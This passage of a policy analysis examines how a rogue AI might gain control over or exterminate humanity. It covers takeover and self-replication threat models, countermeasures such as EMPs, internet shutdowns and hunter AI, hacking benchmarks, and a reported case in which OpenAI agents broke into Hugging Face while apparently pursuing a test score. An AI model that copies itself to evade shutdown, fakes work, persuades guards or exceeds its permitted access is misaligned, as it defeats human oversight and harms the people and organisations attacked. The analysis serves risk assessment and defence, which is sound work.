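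Scenario analysis also can't confirm the hypothesis. One workable route would refute it, but researchers who find none may have missed something. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the study gives no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to three methods. It also considers guessing the plans of something much cleverer than oneself a poor approach. The objection is fair but hard to act on, because nobody can estimate what an unknown plan would require, guard against it or rule it out.

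Scenarios also don't yield probabilities. Vermeer's team distrusted forecasts of extinction from AI, which often put the chance by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. Its own method lists what an attacker would have to get right, but doesn't produce a better estimate. Only tests can show how close current models come to having the necessary skills in hacking and biology.

### Control may come before extinction

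Causing human extinction is far harder than defeating a government. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. If 4,000 were enough, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in two million. Judging by McNamara's figures for the Soviet Union, a state would stop functioning long before that.

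The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND therefore studied the wrong target. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI system that had won control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed it chose.

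Rotterdam shows that a country can surrender after losing very few of its people, but it is weak evidence of what an AI system could do. The bombing came four days into an invasion, when German troops already held much of the country and could occupy the rest. Britain did not surrender under the much heavier bombing of London later that year, when there was no German army in England. An AI system without forces on the ground would be closer to Germany's position against Britain. It would also struggle to convince people that surrendering would keep them safe if they suspected it of planning to kill them all.

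The Observatory adds that an AI system might not need force, because it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire the help it needed. In the comments, one reader objected that the article gives no concrete example of an extinction method that RAND missed. The reply was that a ruler with full control could order some of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and would have no reason to hurry.

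Both sides could be right, because they answer different questions. If an AI system gained lasting control over people, RAND's physical obstacles would matter much less, since the system could use human labour to remove them one by one. The difficulty would then lie in gaining that control. The Observatory says little about how a system would do so, and admits that its account is speculative.

### Could human-level systems win by numbers?

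Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no cleverer than people would be dangerous enough if there were a great many of them. Most earlier writing had relied on a superintelligence that could invent decisive weapons or manipulate anyone.

Karnofsky's calculation depends on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it. If training takes 300 million times as much computation as one copy uses in a year, the developer's hardware can run 300 million copies for a year once training ends. Using researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasting framework, Karnofsky estimated that the developer of the first system able to do any remote worker's job, built in about 2036, could run several hundred million copies. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the American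 armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find more efficient ways to run themselves.

Karnofsky accepted that governments could shut down the few places where most of the copies ran, so he thought the systems would first need an "AI headquarters", a site they controlled and could protect. The systems might use money, threats or promises of good treatment later to persuade human allies to rent one. Or they might keep using a company's data centre while faking the work the company expected of them. Once such a site had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

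All of this assumes, as Karnofsky asked readers to do for the sake of argument, that AI systems wanted to overthrow humanity and would work together to do it. He was trying to show what would happen in that case, not how likely it was. Goldstein's account of gradual institution-building is one attempt to explain how AI systems might come to coordinate.

Karnofsky repeated the argument in a 2023 interview, and *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) summarises it as a warning about an AI "population explosion". A newer version assumes fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the hardware that trains a leading model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at those speeds would do as much work as 20 million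 to 200 million people, which is not so far from Karnofsky's totals and would come nine years sooner.

Amodei adds that the physical world may slow the copies down, which matters a good deal in a conflict. A copy that thinks a hundred times faster than an engineer still has to wait for concrete to set. The headline numbers are also for copies that can use all of the developer's hardware. Escaped copies would have to run on whatever they could rent or steal, and if models get better by doing more computation on each problem, the same chips will support fewer of them. A rogue AI could therefore have far fewer copies than its developer could run. Karnofsky would answer that a modest hidden site could still house a large population, especially if AI systems elsewhere in the economy were helping it.

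### How long AI will depend on people

An AI system needs chips and electricity, and people make, deliver and repair nearly everything needed to supply them. This dependence is the strongest constraint on an AI system that wants to get rid of humanity. As a post from AI Impacts points out, a system that killed everyone without first securing its whole supply chain would be risking its own survival. That risk would deter only a system that cared about the long term. The post notes that people sometimes kill themselves along with others, and an AI system might do something similar.

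Estimates of how long the constraint will last differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that if every human died, AI systems could keep their machinery running and continue to grow in number. They would have to mine quartz, refine silicon, make chips, run power plants and build the robots that do this work. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

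Part of their disagreement is about robots. Factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, in which case better AI could make existing designs much more capable. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them, and a human body can work for decades, partly because it heals.

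Lee also expects production to take a long time. Six years before the interview, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. He estimates that getting from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

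By rough arithmetic, Cotra's timetable is possible, but only if robot production starts doubling almost at once and the robots last. She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If factories made 10,000 useful robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 5 million after nine years and 164 million after fourteen. But if each robot wore out after a week, only about a fiftieth of a year's output would be working at any time, and it would take another six or seven years of doubling to have the same number in service.

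The other part of the dispute is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI on these tasks, since chip production already struggles to keep up with demand, and that a sufficiently general system could learn by trial and error, doing the job badly at first. Clara Collier, who conducted the interview, points out that the commercial incentive is weaker further up the supply chain, where thousands of less profitable products go into making a chip. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps.

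An AI system would not need to be fully self-sufficient to rule. Cotra and Lee can both imagine a society in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks tens of millions is more realistic, because every mine, forest and cable route would need someone on site for the 1 percent of the work that its robots couldn't do. He hopes people would refuse to live like this.

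Their refusal would matter more if Lee is right about how many workers an AI system would need. A system that needed tens of millions of cooperative workers could not release a lethal pathogen or fight a long and destructive war without harming itself. It could still cause blackouts, make threats or take over a government, so its dependence on people protects humanity much better than any particular state. A system that needed only a few thousand workers could treat everyone else as expendable.

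Governments might not notice the change from one position to the other. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may come to be "a software update away" from giving hostile AI a physical form. Their owners would have bought them for ordinary work, and counting them would not show who could take control of them. Cotra also considers possible a much less visible path, in which very capable AI uses laboratories to develop small self-replicating machines and never needs a humanoid workforce. Lee doubts that this would be quick.

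### Three last resorts

If a rogue AI started to spread, the first response would probably be to turn it off, but that may not be simple. Vox reported in a January 2026 article on Vermeer's work that leading models already run across several data centres, and that a system trying to avoid shutdown would copy itself to any servers it could reach. Vermeer told Vox that people then propose "wild options" as if they were viable.

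*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. In the paper's extreme scenario, the rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent, catastrophic danger to human well-being and to the survival of the American government.

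He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He thinks both are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. His gloomy results therefore apply to physical and digital force used by one country in a hurry after earlier safeguards have failed. They don't show that states would be helpless against a system confined to a few known buildings.

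**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a burst of energy that creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits. Vermeer takes 50,000 volts per metre as the peak field strength on the ground, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and possibly destroy the small components attached to it. The field levels off at about this strength, so larger warheads would add little.

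A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak. Only about 100,000 square kilometres get more than three quarters of it. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it at that strength would take

(150,000,000 × 0.1) / 100,000 = 150 detonations

Covering all of it would take 1,500 explosions. Vermeer offers the one-tenth figure as an extreme, notional example, and hitting a list of specific targets would take fewer. But if governments knew where the targets were, they could usually do something less drastic, such as cutting off the electricity.

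Even 150 explosions might not work, because large data centres may be among the better shielded buildings. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside it by a factor of ten, which would cut the 500 volts in the example to 50. Nobody could find out how much equipment would fail without setting off a real pulse. Damage to the power grid is more likely, and would hurt an AI system that relied on the grid, but it would hurt people at least as much. A system with shielded robots and backup copies might recover while the humans fighting it had no electricity or telephones. The pulse would therefore be most effective against an AI system that still depended on human infrastructure, which is the kind least able to carry out an extinction.

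Explosions that crippled the infrastructure of other nuclear powers would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and Vermeer warns that those countries might respond in kind. The United States would also have to wait an unknown time between detonations for the atmosphere to recover, so other governments would see the attack continue while they decided what to do. Explaining it to them first would reduce the risk, but the pulse was attractive because one country could act quickly and alone.

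**Internet shutdown.** A state could shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, all hindered by the internet's lack of a central switch.

The first targets the system that networks use to exchange routes for data. If all the large "Tier 1" companies that form the backbone of the internet withdrew their routes at once, almost everything would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might find new paths through some of the roughly 200,000 smaller networks.

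The second targets the domain name system, which translates names that people can remember into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers, so this looks more manageable. But most lookups would continue to work for about a day, because many other computers keep copies of the records. After that, most people would lose access to nearly every website, while an AI system could carry on using numerical addresses it had stored.

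The third is physical disconnection. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful.

None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would still have to find and delete it, and organise that work without the internet, while hospitals, banks, transport and the armed forces struggled with the same outage.

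**AI against AI.** The last option is to release software that competes with the rogue AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power so that the rogue AI had less. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would track down the rogue AI and remove it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, although they remain highly speculative.

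An AI built to hunt a rogue AI would be difficult to control. It may need a lot of independence to defeat an adversary that adapts, and the more independence it has, the greater the risk that it goes rogue too. Restrictions would make it safer but might also make it lose. Even a kill switch could backfire, because the rogue AI might find it and use it against the hunter. The hunter might, however, have a large advantage in processing power, because governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity from scattered and defended machines.

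Vermeer suggests that states could layer the options, starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse last. These measures could easily interfere with one another. Restricting the internet would make it harder for the hunter to reach infected machines, and a pulse might destroy the data centres that gave the hunter its advantage. He accepts that even the combination might fail, and concludes that states should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing joint plans before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's rehearsal of one such crisis with simulated presidential advisers.

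### Hardening the targets

A state could instead rely on denial, by protecting the things an AI system would attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, hypothesize that denial could work even against a superintelligence. Such a system would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, and defenders could design protections that rely on those limits.

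Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message without an AI system called AIvan reading it. In case AIvan can find stored encryption keys, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. They also add shielding against stray radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They then use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every possible message of that length is equally consistent with what AIvan intercepts, so greater intelligence doesn't help it work out the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want defences to make attacks slower, more expensive and more likely to be noticed, but they don't claim that any defence is perfect.

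AIvan could still try to talk Alice into handing over the key, so the proposal would require several people to approve anything dangerous. If a hypothetical AI system could persuade any one guard 30 percent of the time, and four guards deciding independently all had to agree, it would succeed in about 0.8 percent of attempts (0.3⁴).

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a commentary on the proposal, doubts that these safeguards are strong enough, because people have already beaten several of them. The Stuxnet computer worm got into an Iranian nuclear facility that had no connection to the internet, and an attacker can get around both shielding and encryption by persuading staff to help. In experiments the commentary cites, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and often persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him, although some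 gatekeepers refused.

Stuxnet only partly undermines the proposal. It shows that isolation can fail, but the attack took a great deal of skill and preparation, it damaged one type of equipment, and investigators eventually found it. Difficulty, limited damage and detection are roughly what Vermeer and Heitzenrater say good security should achieve. Their argument is weaker if a single breach would be catastrophic, because slowing down an attacker that needs to succeed only once is of little use.

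The number of targets is a bigger problem. In the commentary's scenario, an AI system kills 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. To prevent this, governments would have to protect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars. With the four guards above, an AI system that tried 500 equally dangerous sites would have a 98 percent chance of getting into at least one. On average, though, it would fail at more than 120 sites before its first success, and someone at each of those sites would have refused and could raise the alarm. The defence would depend on how fast those warnings travelled, and on whether the system had to try the sites one after another or could approach them all at once.

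RAND's approach involves repeatedly testing and revising safeguards, which could take years, and the commentary argues that AI might improve too quickly for that. Encryption and guards would also do nothing against a weapon based on science that people have not yet discovered.

Despite these objections, the commentary recommends that governments try. Keeping an AI system under control at its source protects people only from that system, and anyone with a copy of an openly available model can remove its restrictions. Protecting a power station makes it safer from all AI systems and from human attackers. Vermeer's advice on extinction has the same advantage. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, but opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning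 the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Governments would have reason to do much of this work even if no AI system ever turned against them.

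## Tests and incidents: what AI systems can do now

How soon governments need such defences depends on what AI systems can already do. Researchers have tested models on hacking and biology for several years, and in 2026 several governments and companies suffered real attacks involving AI. This evidence helps show which of the four levels of threat AI has reached, but it does not give a value for p, the chance of victory in the bargaining model.

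### Why a test score is not a chance of victory

Analysts who compare states at least have somewhere to start. The Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, uses a state's share of the world total for six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. The state's score is the average of the six shares:

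CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

If one state scores 0.12 and its rival 0.04, the first has three quarters of their combined capability. That doesn't give it a three-in-four chance of winning a war, because the index leaves out geography, allies, skill and willingness to suffer. The United States failed in Vietnam despite a far higher score than North Vietnam's. But the data go back to 1816, so researchers can test how well the scores predict the outcomes of wars.

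An AI system would score close to zero on the index because it has no population, soldiers or steelworks, and the electricity it uses counts towards the total of the country that hosts the data centre. The index would leave out almost everything that might make the system dangerous.

Goldstein gives seven reasons why AI capabilities are harder to judge than those of a human enemy, beginning with problems with the tests. High scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to convert into odds in a war and can create an illusion of understanding. Several papers have also found systematic flaws in how researchers design benchmarks.

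A war with AI would also be unfamiliar. The two sides might fight over data or parts of the internet instead of land. Biological and chemical weapons might not work on machines, and nobody knows how well other methods of attack would. People and AI systems have no earlier wars to learn from, unlike human rivals, who have often fought before over the same territory.

Goldstein's remaining reasons concern how AI systems behave. A model's strategies emerge from training, so even its developer has little insight into how it will pursue a goal. A model that is fairly predictable in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. He adds that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to foresee how that speed would affect a war.

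Some of these points are stronger than others. Today's language models do not plan attacks in nanoseconds. In the hardest hacking test the British government has published, the fastest success took more than five hours. Foreign governments can be opaque too, as Russia's leaders found when they misjudged Japan in 1904. An AI system is also easier to study than an army in one respect, because researchers can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times.

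Repeating a test doesn't ensure that it measures the right ability, though. The Federation of American Scientists calls for "construct-valid" benchmarks, meaning ones that measure what they are supposed to measure. It also treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and a model's capability is only part of the threat. A test of the model alone therefore can't measure the risk to a particular country. The same model could be a nuisance to a country with well-maintained computer systems and a serious danger to one whose hospitals and power stations run on old software.

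### Simulated attacks on networks

The most detailed public results on hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests advanced models before release. Some of its tests are short puzzles in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

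A real attack involves many steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

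The network in The Last Ones had no security staff defending it and lacked common protective software. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports results for a newer version of the same model. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Cooling Tower is the closest of these tests to RAND's requirement about cyber-physical systems, but still far from it, because the range was a simulation with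 no defenders.

Ten attempts per version is also a small sample. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in nine of their 20 combined attempts at The Last Ones. If the versions were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five.

### A harder network with no planted route

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, including software that automatically detects and blocks some attacks, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way through.

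On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The models had to gain administrative control of a company's research systems without guidance from AISI on how to do it. A third, older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. An unrelated fault cut one of GPT-6 Astra's runs short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also gives the number of runs.

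| Range | Results published | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
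| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Luck is a poor explanation for the last result. A model with a true success rate of 75 percent would get 12 out of 12 only about 3 percent of the time.

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. An attacker with that budget could fail against most of its targets and keep attacking others, as long as the failures did not lead defenders to it.

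AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable claim about the models' abilities, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve their performance. But the models might do worse against a real organisation than they did in the test. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.

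However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many networks in use. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. But he said the test did not show that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

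AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so few governments are likely to have better-informed forecasters. If AISI could be this wrong about one narrow skill a few months ahead, a government could be much more wrong about its chances in a war with AI.

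A test that counts only the final result can make steady progress look sudden, so the change from no successes to complete success may not be the sudden jump in power that Goldstein fears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model with an 80 percent chance at each step completes the attack about 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Partial scores, such as the average number of steps AISI published for The Last Ones, give earlier warning. They matter less to the owner of the network, whose risk depends on whether a model can complete the attack.

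In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI uses the framework to decide which safeguards a model needs, so the label is a reason for caution about releasing Astra, but it doesn't measure what the model could do to a state.

Safeguards on a company's own models may not contain these abilities for long. Help Net Security reports that AISI's work suggests openly available models are four to six months behind the best ones, and that Haigh therefore expects open models with Astra's hacking skills during 2027. Their release would increase the danger from human attackers first. Governments could also no longer track the most capable systems by watching a few companies.

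### Time horizons and their limits

Researchers also try to measure how long a job an AI system can complete without help. They give a model tasks that would take a human expert different amounts of time, then fit a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. This length is the model's time horizon. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

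In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI also analysed METR's data on software engineering and found a doubling time of 4.2 months. Because two separate sets of tasks gave similar results, the trend is less likely to come from an oddity in one of them.

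The method no longer works well for the best models because the tasks are too easy to show the limits of what they can do. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI otherwise keeps the limit, partly because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

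METR has run into the same difficulty. In May 2026 it put Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon at "at least 16 hours", but warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The real horizon could be 20 hours or several times that, and METR would need many more long tasks to measure it.

Experts timed just over a third of AISI's tasks, so the time horizons also depend on estimated lengths for the rest. A long horizon doesn't mean that a model can do every shorter task, because models fail at some things that people do quickly and finish others that people find hard.

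The more serious problem for judging parity is that the tasks don't include an opponent who responds to the model. In a conflict, defenders would repair the flaw the model was exploiting, change the passwords or unplug the machine as soon as they noticed the attack. A model that can work alone for 16 hours on a fixed problem might last much less time against an opponent who adapts, though it might do better if it can finish before anyone notices.

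### Biology and self-replication

Hacking is the best-measured of the dangerous skills. In biology, the gap between knowing and doing is wider. AISI tested models on difficult questions on which people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. It found that the models were far ahead of these experts in biology and catching up fast in chemistry. But it cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory, so it also tests how well models write laboratory instructions and work out why an experiment has failed.

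A randomised trial with real laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), gave a less alarming result. Some novices could use language models, while others had only the ordinary internet. Few people in either group completed all the tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The trial is relevant to rogue AI as well as to terrorism. An AI system without robots would need people to handle its materials. Unless it recruited specialists, those people would be much like the trial's novices and would have the same trouble turning good advice into competent work. But the trial used mid-2025 models, and its failure to find a significant effect does not rule out a moderate one. Nobody has published a comparable trial with late-2026 models, so it is unclear whether the finding still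 holds.

Self-replication is harder to test realistically, because no responsible researcher would let a model copy itself across the public internet. AISI instead tests the component skills separately in controlled conditions. To replicate without help, a system would have to obtain money and computing power, move its own files to the new machines, start running there and avoid removal. As with the 20-step attack, a model that was fairly good at every component might still rarely complete the whole sequence. It might also find a shortcut that the testers had not thought of, in which case testing these components would not measure its ability to replicate.

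### AI-assisted attacks on three governments

Late in 2026 the European Commission, Canada and the United Kingdom each reported attacks that they linked to AI.

The European Commission detected a cyberattack on its systems on 22 October, confirmed it four days later, and disclosed it on 19 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). A spokesman called it "AI generated" and said that the attackers had used a publicly available tool. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. Politico reported that the disruption lasted ten days and affected systems for payslips and medical reimbursements, according to The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). Some digital tools were still offline on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence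 targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). Politico also reported that the attackers might have taken a large amount of personal data, but the Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an attack on the night of 26 November. It took a range of services offline, but payments continued as normal and it found no evidence that anyone's personal details had been compromised, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled. Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled*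 (2026) notes that nobody has said whether AI helped human hackers or an AI agent carried out the intrusion itself.

Canada announced on 30 November that it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks and suspected that attackers using AI-enabled tools were responsible. Its export controls portal went offline but was back within days, according to Khaleej Times' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026).

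All three attacks count as disruption on the four-level scale, and they were fairly mild. Benefits still reached the people who depended on them. As far as the governments have said, much of the interruption came from their own decisions to take services offline while they investigated or made repairs. That precaution is sensible, but it lets an attacker cause trouble without getting very far. The Paypers also reports that technical experts blamed an hours-long grounding of flights across the United States on rushed attempts to fix newly discovered software flaws. If AI keeps finding flaws quickly, the repairs may themselves become a significant source of disruption.

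There is no public evidence that any of the three incidents was coercion. The Commission's spokesman said he was not aware of a ransom demand. The British and Canadian governments had not said who the attackers were or what they wanted.

There is also no evidence that these were cases of rogue AI. People were probably using AI as a tool, and the tools did not let them do anything fundamentally new. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency thought the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. An AI system acting for itself would have the same advantages.

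### An attack by AI agents that nobody ordered

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was much closer to loss of control. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and METR both published reports on it in August.

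The attack harmed a private company but did not disrupt a state. METR found no sign of a larger aim and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them. This fits the worry that training can teach models to pursue a good score in unintended ways.

The number of agents involved is more worrying. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. Goldstein's gradual route to collective action would probably take years, but a shared task was enough for several hundred agents at Hugging Face to cooperate within days, without a government, a treasury or any evident common grievance. However, a three-day break-in is a far smaller undertaking than a war, and the agents were not trying to survive a determined effort to remove them.

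OpenAI took a week to connect the agents to the attack, even though it had their records and strong reasons to investigate. A government investigating an attack from servers in another country would have less evidence.

The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. Probing means looking for a way in, so without further damage it does not count even as disruption. OpenAI nonetheless paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

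### Tests and incidents compared

AISI knows which model it tested, what the model's task was and how often it failed, but nobody was defending the network. In real incidents, attackers face real defences, but outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed, how much of the work AI did or how long the attackers went unnoticed. The Commission and the British department published the dates on which they detected the attacks on them, but not the dates on which the attackers first got in, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took.

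Most of the information about incidents comes from organisations with something at stake. OpenAI reported on its own agents, although METR's investigation partly checked its account. Burnham used the attack on the benefits department to support his case for human control of AI, and any government might prefer to blame a new kind of threat rather than an old flaw it had failed to fix. The official claims may well be true, but the number of attacks that officials call AI-enabled is a poor measure of AI's capabilities.

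The two kinds of evidence do agree that AI makes it cheaper to disrupt organisations with ordinary defences. Neither shows an AI system coercing a government, and neither comes anywhere near defeating one. A test of computer break-ins could not show that in any case. The following abilities would matter a great deal in a conflict with a state, and no public test measures them:

- staying active for months while skilled defenders search for the system
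- recovering after a government has cut off its electricity, money and servers
- keeping large numbers of copies working towards one goal when they can't communicate freely
- running power stations, chip factories and data centres without human staff
- getting a government to accept a demand, which is different from persuading one person in an experiment
- holding territory and getting its inhabitants to work

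Some of these gaps will probably shrink. According to Mathur, AISI plans to test Zero Energy with models starting both outside and inside the network. AISI has also said it wants ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. Such tests could measure how long a model keeps operating after someone notices it, which would be more useful for judging parity than another count of successful break-ins. The last two abilities on the list would be much harder to test because they depend on how whole societies behave under pressure.

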